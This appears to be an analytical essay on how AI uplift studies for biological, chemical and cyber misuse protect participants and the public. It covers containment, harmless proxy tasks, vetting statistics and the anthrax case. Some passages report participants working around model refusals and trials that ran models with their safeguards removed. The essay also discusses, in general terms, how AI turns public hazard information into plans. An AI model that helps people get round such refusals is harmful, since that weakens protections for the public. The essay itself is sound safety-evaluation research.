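OpenAI is fairly open about how its precautions affected the experiment. It stopped at 100 participants, partly to limit exposure, which left 25 in each combination of expertise and condition. On conventional assumptions (a single one-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the smallest difference a comparison of two groups of 25 can reliably detect is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. OpenAI also corrected for multiple comparisons, which raised that threshold further. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations would have meant exposing about 400 people to the material.

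That trade-off affected the result. OpenAI notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and had not needed to correct for testing others. It also argues that, when assessing a model's risk, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. A small sample makes a study more likely to miss a real effect, so a safety precaution that shrinks the sample can also make a reassuring result less trustworthy.

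Security was also the reason for the five-hour limit on sessions, which a real attacker would not face. The limit seems to have had little effect, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. It would have a much larger effect in a study with longer tasks, such as Anthropic's 2026 protocol trial, which gave biologists 16 hours spread over three days.

More seriously, OpenAI's security measures ruled out tools inside GPT-4 such as web browsing and data analysis, which OpenAI thought could have made the model considerably more useful. A similar restriction would be worse today, because current models do much of their work through tools, and a study without tools would test a weaker system than an attacker could use.

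Giving the research-only model to the experts alone also made the two groups harder to compare. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past the refusals. The experts' larger gain from GPT-4 may therefore be partly due to the version they used rather than their knowledge of biology.

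Researchers faced the same problem in cybersecurity. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people attempt simulated attacks, half of them with AI. The model refused a query from half of those with AI, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Leaving the safeguards on is an easy form of containment, but the study then measures the model and its safeguards together. This makes it more useful for judging a product as the public will get it than for judging what would happen if the safeguards failed.

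Vetting can also distort the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that people with security clearances may know much more about the subject than many threat actors would. It also warns that participants from a single organisation may help each other when the study is supposed to measure individual performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recruited the laboratory's own employees. None had experience in a biology laboratory, so they counted as novices, but as staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory they were not typical ones.

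OpenAI also says it needed a considerable budget for participants' pay, software and security. It attributes most of the expense to security requirements it considered non-negotiable and to the number of people and hours involved, but it doesn't break down the total. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. Even if all 50 experts had stayed for the full five hours, their pay would have totaled $25,000, which is little for a large AI company, so the larger costs were probably elsewhere.

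Walsh was more worried about the conflict of interest when companies pay for studies of their own models. Funding a non-profit or university instead doesn't give it access to unreleased or modified models. Containment makes this harder to solve, because the more tightly a company restricts access to a model that doesn't refuse requests, the more independent researchers depend on the company's cooperation to test it.

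### Material that is already public

OpenAI's researchers found a lot of hazardous material online, which is a good argument against these security measures. Since bioterrorism is nonetheless rare, they thought the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or the expertise to use one. If they are right, the locked room and encrypted connection mostly guarded information that was already public.

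Supporters of containment reply that public information is not yet a plan. Someone has to find the relevant pages, notice which ones contradict each other, put the steps in order and work out what is missing. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worry that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic valued it for this ability, saying that it compressed weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. If organising public information is dangerous when a model does it, it should also be dangerous when a study pays people to do it for a day.

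The reply is more convincing for some study materials than for others. The most dangerous item is probably the scoring guide, in which specialists set out what a correct answer contains. Participants' answers are less reliable. In OpenAI's study, very few people scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on any task except ideation, and nothing in its account suggests that participants learned their scores. A participant would therefore have left with a partly wrong answer and no easy way to tell which part was wrong. This suggests that researchers should guard the scoring guide most closely, then the scored answers, and participants' browsing histories least. OpenAI did withhold the guide, but most of the security measures it describes concern the participants and the model.

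The objection is also weaker now than it was in 2024. When the model being tested adds more than GPT-4 did, the control group's ability to find frightening things online is less reliable evidence of how dangerous that model is.

### What developers and governments have disclosed since 2025

Published accounts of more recent studies contain much less about participant protection, and several of those studies used complete tasks instead of split ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It omitted OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment, perhaps because the institute was looking at newer models. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring bioweapons, and one group used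 Claude with its safeguards removed. The participants were contractors from the outside firms SepalAI and Mercor.

Anthropic says it runs trials like this because it needs evaluations that involve real people and "closely mirror our actual threat scenarios". An attacker would have to connect the stages, so a realistic task includes all of them and loses the protection that splitting them would provide.

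The April 2026 system card follows this approach. Besides the protocol trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to produce a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. The card's section on chemical and biological risks covers the participants' qualifications, time, tools and grading, but does not mention background checks, consent, site security or a debriefing.

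In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its own STEM fellows took part in testing for the first time, trying to design an agent capable of mass harm. This was red teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous abilities without a control group, but it exposes them to material similar to that in a controlled study. As in RAND's 2024 study, using insiders partly served as vetting, though Anthropic does not present it that way. The card also says that Anthropic's procurement contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers, but that passage covers fair pay and safe working practices in general, and Anthropic doesn't connect it to the biological testing.

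Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the study that departs furthest from OpenAI's protocol. They invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media, and recruited 527 who had little or no training in the relevant science. Each participant received an attacker's life story, a weapon type and a target, and had six hours to write the rest of the plan in the first person. The organisers sent out a completed sample plan beforehand to show how much detail they wanted. Facilitators, each overseeing about 5 to 15 people in an online workspace, checked at the end of the session that the plans were complete. About a third returned for a second day to improve their plans with a model that Amazon had not yet released.

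Almost all these choices improve the measurement but increase the hazard. A larger sample can detect smaller effects, but it exposes more people. Asking for complete plans shows whether a model helps people connect the stages, but it also means that participants practice connecting them. Technical experts gave the average model-assisted radiological plan a 23% chance of delivering the weapon as intended, and the average biological plan 7%. These are guesses about untested plans, and Amazon says it fixed the radiological problem before releasing the model more broadly. Even so, if the guesses are roughly right, some participants finished the exercise with plans that might work.

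The paper discloses few protections. Staff checked every registrant by hand, but the purpose was to confirm that they met the study's educational criteria and to assign them to a type of weapon. The registration survey asked about citizenship and military and organisational affiliations, but the paper does not say whether anyone was excluded because of their answers. An alias concealed which model participants were using, which protects the experiment and the company more than the public. The paper does not mention ethics review, informed consent, background checks, non-disclosure agreements or a debriefing. Amazon may have done all of these things, but with 527 people writing attack plans, the paper should have said whether it did.

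Smaller studies also use complete tasks. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), an outside provider recruited people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. The participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a virus using either the new Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. Of the 20 people in the results, 17 scored zero. A complete task may be fairly safe to give to people who can't make progress on it, which is an argument for recruiting real beginners, but it becomes less safe as models get better at helping them.

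Governments also run or commission this work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, commissioned RAND to carry out the cybersecurity study by Aguirre and colleagues. RAND's online summary describes the sample, the models and the results but not how participants were protected, which may be in the full report. In biology, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models that can write accurate protocols for experiments, which people have since shown to be feasible in a real laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. It also found in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Participants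 in such studies may gain practical skills as well as knowledge, so knowing how they were chosen and supervised is at least as important when a government institute runs the study as when a company does.

If a public document doesn't mention safeguards, that is only weak evidence that the study lacked them. Companies write system cards mainly to report on models, and a detailed account of a secure site could help an intruder. Paskov and colleagues observe that published uplift results often omit important methodological details because of safety concerns, and cite a 2025 Anthropic system card as an example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to disclose as much about their tasks as safety concerns allow.

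But security concerns cannot explain all of the omissions. Nobody could plan a theft from knowing that participants passed a background check or that a review board approved the protocol. OpenAI published both facts in 2024, along with the general design of its security.

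## The view that participants should work only on harmless stand-ins

Some people would give participants only harmless stand-in tasks, also called proxy tasks. If researchers can find out how much AI helps beginners by having them grow harmless cells, then teaching them to grow something dangerous is an avoidable harm. Supporters of containment, by contrast, accept that participants will handle dangerous material and try to keep it inside the study.

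US rules require researchers to keep risks to subjects as low as sound research design allows, so a review board should turn down a painful procedure if a painless one would answer the same question. Supporters of stand-ins apply the same principle to risks to people outside the study. Their approach also relies less than containment does on judging whether participants can be trusted, because the study produces no attack plan that could be memorised or stolen.

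Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) treat stand-ins as close to a necessity in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They want misuse uplift studies to become a standard part of safety testing, but think that running the actual harmful tasks raises clear ethical and security concerns. They therefore say researchers should use ethically acceptable tasks that approximate the relevant abilities.

Hazardous written tasks are also stand-ins, since volunteers may be asked to write an attack plan but are never asked to build a weapon. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the planning exercise in the Beam trial could not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work. (Reflection, the company that makes Beam, has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.) So participants worked with hazardous information, but the trial did not show whether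 any of them could have acted on it. A harmless laboratory task shows whether people can do the work, but not whether they would have known what to make.

Harmless stand-ins also make larger studies safer, because each extra volunteer adds little danger. Researchers therefore have less reason to keep a study as small as OpenAI's, and the main limits on its size are money and bench space.

### Keeping the biology harmless

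The largest public study of this kind is the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. To test whether AI could help a beginner make a virus from its genetic sequence, they broke the work into stages and chose a harmless version of each. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, assembled DNA using a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. In the last task, participants measured an unrelated, harmless type of RNA.

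Hong and colleagues describe the tasks as chemically and biologically discontinuous, which seems to mean that the materials from different tasks did not fit together into one dangerous product. OpenAI split its written tasks for the same reason, but some of its pieces were hazardous on their own, whereas each piece in the Cambridge trial was harmless. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the virus could not replicate naturally and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

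A biosafety committee and Advarra, the commercial review board, approved the protocol. Biosafety committees consider which organisms people will handle, what could spill or infect someone, and what equipment and training the work needs. They commonly sort organisms into four risk groups by the disease they cause in healthy adults. The bacteria and the virus were in the lowest risk group, and the human cells were in the second lowest. The trial took place in a laboratory with the second of four levels of physical containment.

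A biosafety committee has an unusual job in an uplift study because the researchers deliberately leave beginners without technical help. In most laboratories a supervisor would stop a newcomer from guessing which reagent to use, but guessing was part of the Cambridge trial. Participants had to work out for themselves what they needed, with a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory that included irrelevant reagents, and unlimited attempts.

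The organisers dealt with this by teaching safety separately from technique. All participants completed biosafety training online and in person before starting, and the organisers excluded anyone who could not complete it or would not follow the safety rules. According to Active Site, trained safety officers watched participants throughout while they worked independently. The officers could presumably step in to prevent an injury but had to let an experiment fail.

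AI access did not significantly change how many people completed the three core tasks, although the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

The trial had few of the protections that supporters of containment want. Participants had to be adult novices who spoke enough English to follow written protocols and were available for the whole study. The published criteria do not include a criminal-record check, a nationality rule or references, and the organisers recruited partly through social media and community events. If the materials really are harmless, there is much less reason to investigate the people handling them.

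The choice of AI models is harder to reconcile with the stand-in view. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations. The organisers may have worried that the filters would block questions about making even a harmless virus. But a harmless task limits only what participants handle in the lab, and they can still ask a model about something else. Researchers assigned 77 people to the group with these models for up to eight weeks, and allowed access only during sessions and on study devices, with software that recorded use. A study that combines harmless tasks with unfiltered models still needs some of these containment measures.

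### The Los Alamos rule about failures

The pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had only ten participants, who tried over about three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Half used only the internet, and half also had ChatGPT. The researchers thought the task was a reasonable proxy for procedures that a malicious actor might find useful, and not too dangerous for the volunteers.

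The laboratory's own human-subjects board approved the study before anyone enrolled. Participants gave written consent and completed the training required to work in the laboratory. They worked apart from one another under observation, and a specialist helped anyone who got stuck. The Los Alamos team recommends that future studies watch participants at all times, to collect data and to keep them safe.

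The team also proposes that a task must not use hazardous materials directly and that no probable failure of the protocol may create a hazard. If two harmless substances become dangerous when mixed, a task that supplies both is unsafe even if the protocol never calls for mixing them.

This is a better standard for novices than checking only that the correct procedure is safe, because many of them will not follow that procedure, and some will follow bad advice from a model instead. In early versions of the pilot, ChatGPT often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. That mistake only caused confusion, but a model's instructions could include the wrong chemical, stated just as confidently.

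The rule is much easier to apply to ten closely watched people with a standard set of reagents than to 153 people choosing from an inventory. The risk section in the paper by Hong and colleagues covers the cells, bacteria, virus and RNA, but not what might happen if somebody combined the wrong reagents. The biosafety committee may have examined this risk, and safety officers were there to catch mistakes, but it is the sort of failure the Los Alamos rule is about.

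The Los Alamos team also suggests making an easy task harder by limiting the time, leaving out reagents or mislabelling samples. Mislabelling fits badly with the safety rule, because it creates a new way to fail and people in laboratories normally rely on labels to avoid accidents. Researchers who did this would have to go through the probable failures again.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also argues for formal review of studies that the law doesn't require to have it, because review helps establish the legitimacy of research on how people use AI. That seems right, particularly for studies that companies and governments use to justify decisions, since outsiders often cannot see the tasks and have to trust someone who has seen them. The argument is weaker when it comes to safety, because a board can make a study look respectable without understanding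 its dangers. Stand-ins reduce this problem too, because review boards and biosafety committees know a lot about beginners, consent and low-risk bacteria but very little about attack plans.

### Skills that carry over

A stand-in can measure the relevant skill only if it requires that skill, and people who practise the skill get better at it. The closer the stand-in is to the real task, the more of the skill participants will learn. Researchers can therefore remove the dangerous facts from a study more easily than the dangerous abilities.

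In the Cambridge trial, about 95 of the 153 novices learned to grow cells to the required standard, based on the success rates that Hong and colleagues report. About 23 produced the harmless virus, and nine completed all three core tasks. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, but 42 of the successful cell growers had used only the internet, so a rule that covered only participants with AI would miss nearly half of the people who learned this skill.

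How much protection harmless stand-ins offer depends on what stops most would-be attackers. Many people point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to pick up from written instructions. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this barrier. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a study that teaches novices those skills removes part of the barrier, even if it uses only harmless cells. If the difficult part is instead know-how specific to a dangerous agent, participants learn less that could help them cause harm, but the study also reveals less about whether AI helps people overcome that difficulty.

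The best reply is that universities teach the same techniques to large numbers of students, usually without asking about their criminal records, so somebody who wanted to learn to grow cells could take a course. The 95 people in the Cambridge trial add very little to that number, assuming they keep the skill after eight weeks of practice. Supporters of ordinary review make a similar argument about public information on attacks, but it is more convincing here because many institutions teach people to use a pipette, while few give them a day to write an attack plan.

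Participants in a stand-in study also do not practise thinking like an attacker. They may leave with a useful technique, but they have not spent hours choosing a target and connecting the technique to it. This seems to me to reduce the hazard greatly, but I would not call the study harmless, especially if it lasts for weeks and recruits unvetted participants.

### When a safe task gives the wrong answer

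Avoiding a hazard in the laboratory is not worthwhile if the study then misleads people about the model. A company might release a dangerous model because beginners failed at a badly chosen stand-in, and that release could do far more harm than the participants might have done.

A stand-in can easily turn out too simple or too hard to show whether AI helps. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI finished within two attempts, compared with four of the five with it, so there was little room for AI to help. The specialist's assistance also makes these figures hard to interpret. In the Cambridge trial, the core tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, but only about 6% of all participants did. They calculate that, at that success rate, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling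 of the odds of success.

Some of the choices that made the Cambridge trial safer also removed parts of the problem an attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the stages into one project. The organisers also simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. AI might help most with the parts the trial left out, or it might not help with them at all.

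A later reanalysis shows how easily people can misread a stand-in result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made it look as though most people failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

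But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their final attempt, only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, bad advice from the models accounted for part of the apparent skill barrier, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. A reassuring result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about current models, even on the same task.

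Different tasks can also give very different impressions of the danger. AI made novices far more accurate on the computer-based problems in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it had no significant effect on the core laboratory work in the Cambridge trial. UK AISI's internal studies were less reassuring about laboratory work. Transformer reports that the institute saw novices succeed at hard tasks and found models much more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. These studies used different models and measures, so they do not contradict one another.

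Harmless tasks are also a poor test of safeguards. A model that helps someone grow ordinary cells may refuse to help with a dangerous virus, so a study using a stand-in could overstate the help an attacker would get from the model's public version. Researchers can test refusals separately without volunteers, but they then have to combine two results they never observed together.

Harmless stand-in tasks may be even harder to find for studies of experts. The Cambridge trial directly addressed only whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, discusses expert studies in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He thinks studies of expert teams working on novel weapon designs would be substantially harder, partly because success is difficult to define for something nobody has made before. He also thinks they would need more responsible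 oversight. Established techniques often have harmless versions, but it is less clear what a harmless version of inventing a new weapon would be, or whether the skills an expert gained from it would be any less dangerous.

Trials that use laboratory stand-ins are also slow. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Stand-ins would suit this schedule well, but companies would still have a reason to use hazardous written tasks between the large trials.

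### Checking a stand-in against similar tasks

In response to the worry about mismeasurement, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers validate stand-ins by how well they predict performance on other tasks, instead of relying on an expert's impression that two tasks look alike.

In their example, experts would describe each task with 18 numbers. Four cover its mental demands, such as complexity; six cover fields of knowledge; four cover resources, such as tools; and four cover risk, such as how far the harm could spread. A formula then weights these features and scores how similar any two tasks are. A stand-in would have to predict results on similar tasks before researchers used it to draw conclusions about less similar ones.

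The proposed test for a set of stand-ins and their targets has three steps:

1. Researchers measure uplift on each stand-in and on the corresponding target task.
2. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of uplift figures.
3. They fit a curve that converts a similarity score into the probability that a stand-in is valid, meaning that its correlation with the target reaches a minimum level.

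The paper gives two different minimums for how well a stand-in should predict new results. The main text suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in those results (roughly a correlation above 0.5). The appendix recommends a correlation of only 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. A stand-in that barely met the stricter minimum would still leave about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty for a decision about mass casualties.

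The appendix works through one case, in which designing a way to make a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire dual-use materials. The similarity score is 0.78, and the curve gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)), or 88%, that the stand-in is valid. But Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 to illustrate the calculation, so the result is not evidence that this stand-in, or any other, works. With the same values, a stand-in with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

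A good stand-in should be less harmful than its target, so including risk features in a similarity score may also lower a task's score for being safe. Researchers could give those features little weight, but they would need data to choose the weight.

The method could still be useful without anyone running a dangerous task. Researchers could test whether uplift in producing one harmless virus predicts uplift in producing another that is more difficult to make. If it doesn't, they have little reason to think it predicts uplift on a dangerous virus, and they can discard the stand-in. If it does, they have learned that the result generalises across some safe tasks, but they are still assuming that it extends to the dangerous one. Testing that assumption would require uplift figures for the dangerous task, which nobody has.

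The assumption that results from harmless tasks carry over to dangerous ones could fail for reasons that no harmless task would reveal. Useful information about the dangerous task may be harder to find, the model may be less willing to help, and people may work differently when a mistake could kill them. More data from harmless tasks would make predictions about harmless tasks more precise, but it would not show whether any of these differences exist.

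A high correlation would not be enough for a release decision either. If AI multiplied success on three stand-ins by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and on the corresponding dangerous tasks by 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone who used the stand-in results to estimate the danger would badly underestimate it. To correct for this, researchers would need at least a few measurements from the dangerous tasks.

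For written planning, companies that already run attack-planning trials could test whether a harmless task is an adequate stand-in without exposing anyone new. They could ask the same participants to plan something harmless of similar length and difficulty. If uplift on the harmless plan tracked uplift on the attack plan across several models, later studies could use the harmless version alone. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to maintain secure registries of results, which would make it easier to pool such comparisons. This approach would not work for laboratory studies, because the comparison would require novices to handle a dangerous agent.

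## Can screening keep a dangerous participant out?

Some volunteers will continue to work with hazardous material until somebody shows that harmless tasks predict performance on dangerous ones, so organisers will have to decide who takes part. Vetting is the only safeguard in these studies that could stop a dangerous person from learning anything at all.

Organisers may want to know whether applicants intend harm, how skilled they already are, or whether they can keep a secret. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. A well-meaning student might tell friends about a task, while someone planning an attack has strong reasons to be discreet.

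Published studies screen mostly for skill, for scientific reasons. Hong and colleagues required laboratory inexperience but set no criterion for intent. Zhang and colleagues classed people as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Skill also matters for safety, because experts need to learn less before they become dangerous, although novices have more to learn from a study. Somebody who hid their experience to get into a novice study would spoil the data and be better able to use whatever they learned.

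### What each check can detect

An identity check is the simplest form of screening and probably the most reliable. It confirms that applicants are who they claim to be, but not what they intend to do. The other checks depend on it, because a search under a false name finds nothing about the real applicant.

A criminal-record check shows convictions and sometimes pending charges. It can exclude someone with a history of violence, but a first-time attacker may have no record, and most offences have little to do with terrorism.

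Citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) describes an analysis of about 170 US citizens who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. The analysis covers only citizens, so it cannot show whether foreigners are a greater risk.

References can reveal how someone behaved at work. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the NSABB, which advises the US government on biosecurity, recommended speaking to former employers instead of relying on reference letters. This works better for a biologist with ten years of work experience than for a student who answered an advertisement.

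An interviewer can ask why someone wants to take part and notice inconsistent answers, but a careful liar may pass. Wisnubroto, Khairul and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing and countering insider threats and radicalism in an Indonesian research reactor*, used background data and interviews to assess 20 reactor staff and judged them all unlikely to be a threat. The group probably contained no dangerous people, so the study cannot show whether interviews would detect one.

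Psychological assessments can identify major mental disorders, but NSABB thought that using them to identify malevolent intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Employers use integrity tests, which ask about honesty and past conduct. The National Research Council found that these tests are valid predictors of ordinary workplace misconduct, such as theft, but that nobody had linked the scores to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security.

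A security clearance combines several checks. Investigators look at criminal history and terrorist ties, and also at finances, drug use, foreign contacts and earlier security violations. This is the most thorough way to judge whether someone can keep secrets, but it is expensive and typically takes months. It is also hard to interpret, because people with large debts or relatives abroad mostly don't betray anyone. Motives change as well. Money was the only motive for 74% of the Americans in the espionage analysis who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 7% of those who began in or after 1990. (That 7% was one person, so the later group was very small.)

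### The arithmetic of a rare threat

Even a fairly good check performs badly when almost nobody is dangerous. In an invented example, 1 applicant in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check catches half of the dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million applicants, 100 are dangerous. The check flags 50 of them, along with 49,995 harmless people, so only about 1 flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous. The organisers admit the other 949,955 people, including 50 dangerous ones, or about 1 in 19,000.

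The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, all of which are equally invented.

| Dangerous applicants | Share of them caught | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous among those flagged | Dangerous among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 5% | 1 in 560 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
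| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 19,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |

When dangerous applicants are rare, their rate among those admitted is roughly their original rate multiplied by (1 − share caught) ÷ (1 − share wrongly flagged). In the first row, the multiplier is 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. Reducing false alarms means fewer harmless applicants are rejected, but it barely makes the admitted group safer. The reduction in risk depends almost entirely on the share caught, which is also the number for which there is the least evidence.

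Adding a second check may help less than expected, because real checks probably miss many of the same people. Somebody with no convictions, a steady job and a pleasant manner would get through most of them. If two checks instead made independent mistakes, and each caught half of the dangerous people, a quarter would get past both. The rate of dangerous people among those admitted would fall to about 1 in 36,000, and the checks would wrongly exclude nearly 10% of harmless applicants.

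The National Research Council gives a similar example for lie detectors, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also wrongly flag 1,598 loyal employees. If the examiners reduced the false alarms to about 40, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

Even on this arithmetic, screening is worth some trouble if the possible harm is mass casualties. On the first set of assumptions, it halves the chance that a study of 100 people includes at least one dangerous participant, from about 1% to about 0.5%. Wrongly excluding people also does less harm to uplift studies than to laboratories. As the Council points out, a manager with plenty of qualified applicants can turn some away, while a laboratory that needs a rare specialist cannot easily do so. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and needed only a few hundred, so wrongly excluding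 5% would have made very little difference to their recruitment.

The arithmetic is a much better argument against treating a flagged person as a suspect. In the first row, 999 out of 1,000 flagged people are harmless. Organisers could reasonably decline to enrol anyone who is flagged, but they would have no good reason to tell anyone else why.

### Evidence from pathogen laboratories

US laboratories have screened people who handle dangerous pathogens for more than two decades. Anyone who wants access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe potential threats, must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crime, drug use and mental health, and the FBI searches federal databases. The law excludes, among others, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug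 users, anyone a court has committed to a mental institution, and people federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism.

Very few people fail the screening. By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192, or 0.6%. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. Appeals at that time could only correct factual errors, so at least 11% of the refusals apparently rested on wrong information. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these laboratories, counted 8,902 people with approval and 18 people the FBI had identified as restricted that year. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a mental-health finding against them. None was restricted for terrorist ties, but the programme's table covers only one of the two statutes that bar people.

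These figures are hard to interpret. Laboratories may reject unsuitable people before the FBI sees them, dangerous people may not apply, or the check may miss them. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could tell from the refusal rate whether the process was flawed, because nobody knew how many candidates were high-risk. The programme also reports no known illness or death among the public from work with select agents in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. This could be because screening has worked well or because hardly anybody has wanted to misuse the agents.

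Some institutions go further with personnel reliability programmes, which the US government first developed for nuclear and chemical weapons. These can include psychological tests, lie detectors, drug tests, medical examinations and credit checks, followed by continued monitoring. In 2009 NSABB reviewed several and found little evidence that the extra assessments could identify an insider threat. It advised against requiring such a programme nationally, partly because it feared driving good scientists away. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about tests for potential terrorists. Neither body showed that the extra checks fail, and attacks by insiders are so rare that a proper test would need an enormous number of people or a very long time.

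Both bodies had more confidence in managers and colleagues who know each other well. According to the National Research Council, insiders rarely act without warning, and trained people can often spot the signs. *Pathogen Security* reports that laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now brief staff every year on recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour.

A proctor who meets a volunteer for five hours in an uplift study does not know how that person normally behaves. Supervisors have a better chance of noticing unusual behaviour in an eight-week laboratory trial, or when the participants are the organisation's own staff, as in RAND's study. But nobody monitors participants after the last session. The FBI receives automatic notice when someone approved for access to select agents is arrested, and by 2009 it had begun rechecking names about every six months. Organisers of uplift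 studies have not disclosed any comparable checks.

### The anthrax letters

The best-known failure of screening is the case of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008 of an apparently intentional overdose, so no court tested that conclusion. The scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011).

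If the FBI was right, the screeners had missed a great deal. CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press report from 2011, describes the findings of an expert panel that studied Ivins's psychiatric records after his death. Ivins had left a long history of psychiatric problems off his annual medical forms. But he had given investigators the name of a psychiatrist he saw before the laboratory hired him in 1980, and had signed waivers that would have let them read his records. They never interviewed her or read the records. The Army gave him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the letters. In his final months at the laboratory, colleagues saw him deteriorating and did not report it.

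The panel thought Ivins's history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the screeners had known about it. One lesson is that the screeners did their job badly, and that self-disclosure is a weak check when nobody follows it up. It is less clear that a stricter rule would work in general. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, whereas a screener in 1980 would have had to apply the same standard to many people with psychiatric histories who never hurt anyone. None of the panel's members believed in a "bioterrorist profile", according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The National Research Council also cites a review which found that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Excluding people with psychiatric histories might have stopped Ivins but would probably miss most terrorists.

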